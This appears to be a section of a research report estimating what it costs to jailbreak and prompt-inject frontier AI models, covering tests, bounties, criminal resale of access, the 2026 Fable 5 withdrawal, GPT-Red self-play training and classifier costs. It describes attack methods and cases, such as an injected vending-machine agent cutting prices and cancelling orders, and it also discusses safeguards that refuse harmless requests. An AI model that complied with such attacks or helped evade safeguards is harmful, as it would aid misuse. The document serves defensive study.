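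FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks, written in advance. It left out adaptive attacks, which use the target's replies to improve the next attempt, because running them against every request would have cost too much. PAIR and the trained attack generators in the earlier sections are adaptive. This omission matters more for the two strongest models, since adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most resistant models, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore weak evidence of what a persistent attacker would pay.

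The estimate of more than $14,000 for those two models needs even more caution because it is a statistical lower bound that depends on how much FAR.AI tested. A longer unsuccessful search would raise it. As a rule of thumb, a search that spends a given sum and finds nothing can rule out, with 95% confidence, an average price below about a third of that sum. The whole random search of Grok 4.5 cost about $3,650, so its failure in biology rules out only prices below about $1,200, even counting the money spent on the other four domains. But the report gives the same bound, $14,200, for Grok in biology as for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

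The bound also stays at $14,200 when the attacker skips screening, even though this raises the other prices at least fourfold. It therefore seems to be a general ceiling for the test rather than an estimate for each model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly resisted these attacks far better than the other two, but the evidence that attacking them costs over a hundred times more is weaker than the headline suggests.

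### Why some providers' models cost more to break

Part of the difference comes from filters that act before the model answers. FAR.AI sent each service plain requests, with no jailbreak, and recorded how often the service rejected them before the model wrote anything. Gemini's service rejected 99% of the biological requests and almost none of the others. Grok's rejected 82% of the biological requests, 39% of the chemical ones, and few or none in the other three domains. Biology was the only domain in which neither model had a universal jailbreak.

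Partial early filtering does not seem to help much. Grok's filtering was second best in chemistry, yet chemistry was also its cheapest domain for the modelled attacker to break. Claude Fable 5's service rejected every harmful request in all five domains. Defences other than early filtering can also work. GPT-5.6 Sol's service rejected only about 1% of chemical requests at the early stage, but the attacks still failed, so the model's own refusals or the service's later filters must have stopped them.

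FAR.AI's ranking, like the robustness index in the section on economic models, does not account for refusals of harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines tests of whether refusals hold up under common attacks with tests of whether models answer harmless questions.

Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to sustained investment. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July, so both had more than a year to find and repair weaknesses. In its test, FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the companies' previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

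A new model from a less well-defended provider may be no harder to break than the old one. Grok 4.5 blocked the biological jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but had at least as many working jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains. FAR.AI found a more extreme case in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, and that a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked on it unchanged. The attacker's fixed cost was therefore close to zero.

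Other testers have found a similar order, at least for the summer of 2026. The security company F5 added Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 to its rankings in August, and its *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026) put Fable at the top for security and Grok at the bottom.

These rankings can change quickly. A later version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* places Grok 4.7 High third, behind two Claude models. If that result holds up in other tests, SpaceXAI has closed much of the gap within a few months, and the $58 price may no longer apply to its newest model.

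Providers still differed in November 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that runs red-teaming contests, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In its test on chemical weapons, the chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 tries per success on Gemini and 71 on GPT. This fourfold difference is much smaller than the gap in FAR.AI's prices, but those were for universal jailbreaks, which are much harder to get than one successful attempt. An attacker who is free to choose a model needs to pay only the price of attacking the cheapest adequate one.

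### Expert hours, from ten minutes to seven hours

Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute attack models in cooperation with the companies that make them. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says these experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. With these jailbreaks, the models gave forbidden information almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

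The report's best-known figure comes from biological misuse tests on two unnamed models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier model and more than seven hours to break the later one, about 40 times as long. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer.

To break the earlier model, the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness, but the later model required developing a new attack. The 40-fold increase in expert time therefore mostly reflects the failure of ready-made attacks. If someone published the seven-hour jailbreak and the developer did not fix the weakness, the next attacker might again need only minutes.

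The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the same increase as happening "between model generations". The Institute has published only two data points and doesn't say whether the models came from the same company, so the figures don't establish a steady trend within one family of models, though the phrase could suggest one.

The time needed to break a model at any given moment also depends greatly on what the attacker wants. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a December talk by a member of the Institute's staff, compared five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A single figure for a model can therefore be wrong by a factor of 30. Developers often build extra filters for biology alone, and few ordinary users need the help that those filters block.

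The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in the success rate of attacks from a public contest. This seems to conflict with the capability-gap law of Panfilov and colleagues, in which stronger targets are much harder to break. But Panfilov and colleagues mostly tested open-weight models that had no protection beyond their own refusals, and measured each target against a particular attacker model. The contest used human attackers and models from companies that had invested very different amounts in safety. The Institute concludes that resistance depends mainly on how much a company invests in safety.

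OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the company's strongest set of safeguards. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version.

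FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the same model about two months later. The updates may have helped, but FAR.AI also used only fixed attacks, while the Institute's experts could learn from each reply. Six hours of expert work costs $600 at an assumed $100 an hour, so one skilled person may be able to afford to jailbreak a model even if it resists 1,500 ready-made combinations.

Some of the universal cyber jailbreaks that the Institute found in GPT-5.6 before its release took only hours to develop, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the jailbreaks reported to it, but the Institute expected further red teaming to find similar attacks. A criminal with the same skills but less information about the safeguards would probably need longer.

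In February 2026, the Institute also reported an automated attack that beat two leading classifiers, for about $330 per run on one and $210 on the other. The attack took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. The price per run is close to what FAR.AI paid for each jailbreak on the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a first attacker would spend most of their money on development. At $100 an hour, three months of one person's full-time work comes to about $50,000, or about 150 times the price of the more expensive run.

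### The direction of prices

The price of attacking a model that nobody updates, such as a downloaded open-weight model, should fall as new methods and stronger attacker models appear. Neither FAR.AI nor the Institute has tracked this price for one unchanged model over time, so we don't know how fast it falls.

Hosted models are different because their safeguards change. When a developer repairs a weakness, the price of an attack rises again, at least until someone finds another weakness. For example, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its release, because of a cyber jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the company had addressed the jailbreak by the time the model returned on 1 July. In mid-June, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) had concluded that even the most thoroughly tested models remain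 breakable under sustained automated attack. FAR.AI tested the repaired version two weeks after its return but did not run that kind of attack, so whether the conclusion still holds is unknown.

The best-defended new models now cost more to attack. In 2024 or 2025, an expert could use a publicly known weakness to break a leading model in 10 minutes. By July 2026, none of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations was universal against the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models. This has changed some experts' minds. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview about the leaderboard.

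The increase is clearest for attackers who rely on ready-made methods. For experts, the time needed for an attack rose from minutes to hours in biology, and in cyber it was still hours in 2026. These figures don't show that progress has stopped, because cyber is harder to defend without blocking legitimate work, and the Institute has published no comparable 2026 figure for biology. But they suggest that in the first half of 2026, a skilled team with good information could still break the best-defended models in cyber for less than $1,000 of labour.

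## Bounties, resold access and reported misuse

Developers' bounties and the criminal trade in AI access give some evidence of what a jailbreak is worth to a buyer and which route a real attacker would choose, which laboratory tests can't show. These prices need careful interpretation, however.

### What developers pay for jailbreaks

Anthropic has run two challenges in which outsiders tried to break its classifiers, with different results. The first was the $15,000 bounty mentioned in the introduction, in which 183 people actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody found a universal jailbreak. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but it relied on a fault in the system that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

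The second was a week-long public demo in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got through all eight questions, none of them in the first five days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000, including $20,000 for the universal jailbreak.

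That total works out to about $15 per hour of participants' time. At the $100 an hour assumed in the previous section, 3,700 hours would cost $370,000, more than 18 times the prize for the universal jailbreak. A single skilled attacker would probably spend much less, because most of those hours came from people who failed, and many of them presumably tried the same ideas. The demo was also easier than a real attack, because an automated grader showed participants when an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

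One challenge had no successes and the other had a single success, but this difference doesn't show that the first system was stronger. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, 4,720 hours without a success rule out an average below about 1,600 hours per universal jailbreak, and the demo's single success in 3,700 hours is consistent with that. For the newer classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues report over 1,700 hours of red teaming in which no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions, which rules out only averages below about 570 hours. The calculation treats every hour as equally productive, which is clearly wrong when some testers are much better than others.

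OpenAI's prizes for biology jailbreaks have risen. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same $25,000 for only five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and made the programme permanent and private. OpenAI did not mention in the announcement whether anyone had won, and participants sign a non-disclosure agreement.

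OpenAI may have raised the prizes because it thinks the task has become harder. Its tests of GPT-5.5 give some support for this. Persistent experts could get past the model's refusals, but OpenAI says its full set of safeguards blocked the serious biology jailbreaks they found. A company might also raise a prize because more is at stake, or because too few skilled people applied.

OpenAI pays up to more than three times the biology prize for an ordinary software flaw, according to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. One possible reason is that such a flaw can hurt the company and its customers directly, while most of the damage from a biological attack would fall on other people.

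Gray Swan announced a larger prize fund in October 2026, but for prompt injection against AI agents. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios appeared each week until early November, so the $300,000 is the budget for a whole contest, not the price of one attack.

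### Why a bounty measures neither cost nor criminal value

A bounty is one buyer's offer, and it can be far from what the work costs. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal cyber jailbreak in GPT-5.5 with about $600 of labour, while OpenAI was offering $25,000 for a biology jailbreak of the same model. Biology may well be harder, though, and the Institute had OpenAI's cooperation.

Contestants must also consider the chance of losing. Someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning $25,000 can expect an average of $250, which pays for two and a half hours of work at $100 an hour. If only the first winner gets the money, each new entrant gives the others less reason to keep working. An unclaimed prize may mean that the model is very hard to break, or that nobody found a long attempt worthwhile.

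Many people who try to jailbreak models aren't doing it mainly for the money. Anthropic announced the cash prizes for its demo only on the third day, so the first participants had signed up without the promise of a prize. People also publish jailbreaks for the attention. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker who claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, though Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak.

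Higher prizes may also partly reflect a shortage of able testers. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September 2024, contestants broke some Chinese open-source models within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though usually no more than about a day. The best contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking today's agents takes much more technical skill, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. He still thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience.

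A developer buys a jailbreak to close it, whereas a criminal wants to use it for as long as possible. Its value to the criminal depends on how much better it is than the next-best option. Suppose a fraud would earn $50,000 with a jailbroken leading model and $49,000 with an open-weight one (invented figures). The jailbreak is then worth at most $1,000 to the criminal. If no other model could do the job, it might be worth the full $50,000. Even then, the person who found it might prefer a smaller legal payment from the developer to the risk of dealing with criminals.

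### What criminals buy and sell

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces now sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services. Buyers don't need to know how to jailbreak a model. The seller pays the fixed cost of developing the method and spreads it across customers. Unlike a researcher who publishes, the seller also has a reason to keep the method secret, which may delay the developer's fix.

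Resold access is a different product, in which the reseller lets customers use a hosted model through accounts that aren't theirs, some of which may be stolen. *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report from the security company Sophos, describes a flaw in LiteLLM, software that connects businesses to several AI providers. Attackers exploited the flaw within 36 hours and targeted databases containing the keys that give access to those providers' models.

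When an attacker uses a stolen key, the victim pays for the queries and the provider bans the victim's account. In the invented example from the earlier sections, bans add 20 cents to the cost of each query. If a stolen key costs $20, instead of the $200 assumed for a new account, they add only two cents. Identity checks are also much less effective, because the provider has checked the victim rather than the attacker. However, the provider's refusals and classifiers normally still apply to a resold account, so the buyer may also need a jailbreak.

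Reliable prices for these goods are scarce. Advertised prices are also hard to interpret, because a seller could offer an ordinary open-weight model under a new name and many buyers wouldn't notice. So it is unclear whether criminals pay more or less than the laboratory estimates for comparable help.

### Which routes attackers take

The clearest public statement about attackers' choices comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In November 2026, its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described a wave of attacks since September that used "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally intended for red teaming that lets AI agents carry out much of an attack. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the agency as attributing the lower cost of these attacks to the wide availability of such frameworks, "combined with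 cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the programming interface to a hosted model.) In that statement, the agency does not say whether attackers more often use open models or illegal resellers.

This roughly fits the argument that attackers use the cheapest model that can do the job. Work of this kind doesn't need the strongest model because, according to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and their tools gave them no capability beyond what a typical attacker could already get.

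We can't tell, though, whether safeguards pushed these attackers towards open models. They may have tried a leading hosted model and met too many refusals, or picked an open model from the start because it was cheap and private. The demand for resold access suggests some of them still want hosted models enough to buy access illegally. A provider can see when a banned user stops sending requests, but not whether that person gave up, downloaded another model or came back with a stolen key. Incident counts also leave out people who gave up, so they may miss the safeguards' greatest benefit.

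Developers' own reports show a different group of attackers. In a 2026 analysis of people who misused Claude, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out by the techniques they asked for, not by the platform they used. As more attackers learn to use AI for advanced techniques, Anthropic expects the main difference to become scaffolding, the code and tools that an attacker builds around a model so that it can link the stages of an attack without help. It cites a cyber-espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025, which had a risk score of 100.

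Scaffolding is a fixed cost that an attacker does not have to pay again after a ban. If the software works with several models, an attacker who loses one account can connect it to a different model. A jailbreak designed for one provider's safeguards is less likely to work against another's.

Each of these sources misses some attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. Investigators who start from the victim's side see the attack but often can't see the model behind it. Sophos was able to confirm one attacker's use of AI only because the attacker's framework was still on a device it could examine. It thinks AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security company can prove. The NCSC adds that current frameworks are noisy and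 easy to detect. Quieter attackers are therefore probably underrepresented, and they may well make different choices.

### The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led to a far larger loss for Anthropic than any bounty. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). It had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

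The legal site Just Security notes that the government published neither the order nor the reason for it, so the explanation comes from Anthropic and the press, which both point to a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

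People disagreed about how serious this was. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed Anthropic's response to the problem. A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the findings told Fortune (2026) that the research wasn't meant for offensive purposes. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and reports that all eight could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak was almost useless to a criminal, who could have got the same help from other models without a jailbreak, though Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion.

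Neither Anthropic nor the government has said how many hours or queries the Amazon researchers needed. The order came three days after the public release, but we can't infer from that how long the work took. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The company had accepted that people would find narrow jailbreaks, and aimed to make universal ones "very expensive to produce". If the Amazon researchers found a narrow jailbreak quickly, that would be consistent with this aim.

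The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but that also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The company had lost almost three weeks of sales of its newest models over a weakness that it says gave attackers nothing new.

If a jailbreak can get a product taken off the market, the firm has a strong reason to spend more on safeguards, even when other people would bear most of the harm. But if a trivial jailbreak brings the same penalty as a universal one, the firm may spend the money on preventing the jailbreaks most likely to alarm officials rather than those that would help criminals most.

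As a remedy, Anthropic has proposed a common severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can get it. Effort is close to what this report calls marginal cost, and availability is close to fixed cost, so a published score could also be a rough guide to price.

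### Whether cheaper attacks have caused more harm

In early November 2026, British officials said companies were finding and fixing many more software flaws. The project behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. However, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

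Both statements may be right, because some criminals may be using AI for attacks they would otherwise have carried out by hand. To show that lower costs caused more harm, we would need to know the total number of successful attacks and the resulting losses, and what both would have been without the cheaper tools. Defenders' use of AI complicates the comparison, because attackers can no longer use the flaws that defenders fix first.

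The NCSC says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen, so cheaper attacks may do a lot of damage to careless organisations but little to well-run ones. If Carlini and colleagues are right that cheaper attacks lead attackers to smaller targets, much of the extra harm will fall on organisations that are less likely to notice or report an attack.

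## What defenders spend and what it buys

Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales over one reported jailbreak, so developers have good reason to find such weaknesses first. OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent hours on its automated search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, or about 80 years of computing on a single A100. At the $1.50 an hour assumed earlier for renting an A100, the search cost roughly $1 million. This is only an estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published what it pays for computing. At prices from $1 to $3 an hour, the cost would range from $700,000 to $2.1 million.

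OpenAI gives results only for the best jailbreak it found, so we can't work out an average cost per jailbreak. That jailbreak's success rate on CyberGym tasks fell from 10% to zero after repairs. The automated search missed some of the universal cyber jailbreaks that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found. People and search software may tend to find different jailbreaks. If so, spending a second million dollars on the same search might achieve less than a few weeks of expert work.

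### Why the defender's bill is not comparable with an attacker's

The Institute broke GPT-5.5 with about $600 of labour, less than a thousandth of the sum spent on defence. The two sums aren't directly comparable, because an attacker can stop at the first jailbreak that works, while the developer has to keep looking for others.

On the other hand, the developer pays for the search once, and each repair protects the model against everyone who would have used that jailbreak. Suppose the repairs add $500 to the cost of finding a working jailbreak. Once 2,000 attackers have each searched for their own, they have spent an extra $1 million in total, as much as OpenAI spent on its search. If one of them publishes a jailbreak, the rest avoid the extra cost until OpenAI fixes that jailbreak too.

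The developer also searches for weaknesses under much better conditions than an outside attacker. OpenAI's testers can often read the model's private reasoning and the exact wording of the safeguard policies, which helps them see why an attack failed, and they don't risk a ban. An outsider would probably need more attempts to find the same weakness.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 200,000 A100-equivalent hours for one part of the automated testing of the next model, or about $300,000 at the same assumed price. The figure covers only the computing used by the target model, not the attacker models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI cut its spending. OpenAI also says that better attackers now find more with the same computing. Jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer produced working exploits, but the search for new techniques found more jailbreaks, which OpenAI then had to address.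 Testing is therefore a recurring cost, even for a developer that repairs everything it finds.

### GPT-Red, an attacker trained at full scale

One of those better attackers is GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the training run as the largest documented one devoted to the safety of a language model. The run used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning that turns a recent GPT-5 model into a product. OpenAI hasn't published the amount, so we can't work out what the run cost.

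The training method is self-play, in which an attacker and several defender models learn by competing with each other. Each round works roughly as follows:

1. The system picks a realistic task, such as summarising emails, and one of the defenders to carry it out.
2. It gives the attacker a harmful goal and one place to put its text, such as the body of a single email.
3. The attacker tries out versions on the defender, sees how it reacts, and submits a final one.
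4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one if it resists and still completes its task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones. The variety of defenders also matters. In early trials with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, as the question-writing model of Perez and colleagues had in 2022. With many, it learned to probe each one for its particular weaknesses.

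OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of a 2025 prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). Training accounts for only part of this difference. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the target repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

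GPT-Red also succeeded outside the contest, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An outside attacker who built a similar simulation would leave few failed attempts in the operator's records.

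### How far the protection carries over

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and reports that 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect injections, which reach the model through outside material instead of from the user, succeed more often.

The table compares GPT-Red's results with those of attacks that Gray Swan collected from its own contests. Gray Swan reports the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The last row gives the equivalent chance per attempt, assuming attempts are independent and equally likely to work.

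| Attacks | Success against GPT-5.6 Sol | Success against GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct, per attempt | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| GPT-Red, indirect, per attempt | 3.8% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, indirect, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, indirect, per attempt (estimate) | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Between the two models, GPT-Red's success rate on indirect injections fell by a factor of 18. The success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell by a factor of only about 3.5, by the estimate in the last row. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red's kind of attack, which could explain the difference if part of the improvement is specific to that attacker. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different scenarios and Gray Swan selected its attacks.

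Wallace and colleagues' tests also suggest that protection carries over only partly to attacks the model hasn't seen. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all coding-agent tasks out of the training. The model resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks in these tests. This is a large improvement, but the failure rate is still far higher than the one in 2,000 for direct injections.

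There is less evidence that the protection extended to jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red had less training. In OpenAI's test with attackers that adapt over several turns, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. Without classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology requests, and GPT-5.5 refused 11.5%.

Astra refused 97.3% of the same biology jailbreaks after OpenAI improved its robustness training. Attacker models had written these prompts to break earlier GPT models, so the test is unusually hard for those models and probably easier for Astra. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra didn't improve just by memorising one attacker's style.

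### What classifiers cost to run

Classifiers are a continuing expense, unlike a search for jailbreaks. For a hypothetical company that spends $1 billion a year on computing to answer users, a classifier that adds 23.7% to that spending would cost $237 million a year, and one that adds 1% would cost $10 million. Even the cheaper classifier would cost about ten times as much a year as OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

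Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that classifiers guarding a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons increased inference compute by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If each attempt costs the same, a successful jailbreak becomes about 20 times as expensive. These rates are for a fixed collection of attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the classifiers would probably do better.

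In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, classifiers seem to have stopped many more attacks than refusal training did. The researchers ran a sample of the prompts that people had used to attack their prototype against several versions of the system. About 16% worked on a model with no safety training and 14% on one trained to refuse. With a classifier checking the prompts, the rate was 2%, and with a second one checking the replies it was 0.5%. The 16% rate was probably so low because testers had disguised their questions so heavily that even an unguarded model gave a poor answer.

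Cunningham and colleagues then looked for ways to reduce the cost. They compared four systems by how many attack attempts testers made per serious weakness found. A weakness counted as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Attempts per serious weakness | Ordinary traffic refused |
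|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 53,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 113,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 27.8 | 114,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first improvement was to check the prompt and reply together, because some replies look harmless on their own, but this made the system more expensive. The next change reduced the cost by screening all traffic with a small classifier and sending only about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier still accounted for 77% of the remaining cost because it had to process everything.

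The last system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal values that the model already computes. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier for a further check, and that check accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

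There is very good evidence that classifiers have become cheaper, but weaker evidence that they have become more robust. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system and only one in the newest, but they made far fewer attempts on the newest. If it were as weak as the older system, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding at most one weakness in that many attempts.

The testers' skill matters too. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. An unclaimed bounty may therefore overestimate the cost to the best attackers.

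These figures leave out the cost of training the classifiers. A probe also has to fit the model whose internal values it reads, so a developer needs a new one for each new model.

### What safeguards cost honest users

Sharma and colleagues' best results for robustness and for low refusal rates came from different systems. Their prototype withstood an estimated 4,720 hours of attack but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A later version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but it covered only chemical weapons, and they tested it with automated attacks instead of paid testers. When they applied the later method to the prototype's wider range of weapons topics, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

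Anthropic describes the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38-point figure from 2025. The drop is about a third from the older system in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The two intermediate systems refused less than the newest one.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, measured the same trade-off in OpenAI's models. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

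Whether this is a good exchange depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose one in a thousand biology requests is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, Astra's safeguards would stop about 17 more of the 100 harmful ones and refuse about 3,700 more harmless ones. That is roughly 220 harmless requests refused for each extra harmful one stopped. Stopping a pandemic would justify refusing far more, but a developer would find that rate hard to justify for harms that are minor or easy to cause without AI.

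Safeguards disrupt harmless use most in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, and that this can inconvenience harmless users. If the safeguards block a request in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user can retry it on a less capable model.

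OpenAI also tested how much of a defender's work Astra completes with and without Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for vetted security professionals. One set of tasks involved writing code that proves a flaw is exploitable, which helps a company decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the default safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. Honest professionals who haven't joined the programme therefore lose most of this help, and some will presumably turn to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face's staff did in July.

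In its September account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI warned that they may also interrupt long-running agents or work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but when a business uses Astra through the API, the task stops.

### How extra computing helps each side

Attackers get more from extra computing if they learn from each attempt. Wallace and colleagues compared two ways for the same attacker model to use a fixed number of queries. The model either made independent attempts, as in Best-of-N, or tested an attack, studied the reply and revised the attack. Revising succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. An estimate of attack costs based on Best-of-N may therefore be too high for an attacker with a large budget.

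Defenders gain more from training against an attacker that keeps improving. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three opponents: a fixed attacker model, a fixed one that could test its attacks first, and one that learned through self-play. The defender trained through self-play became robust fastest and ended up the most robust, but this method requires the developer to train two models instead of one.

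Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data and found that the larger ones consistently caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. More training data also helped. But a larger classifier costs more to run on every message, while extra training data is a fixed cost. A developer with a high-traffic service would probably do better to spend first on data and on ways to avoid running the large classifier.

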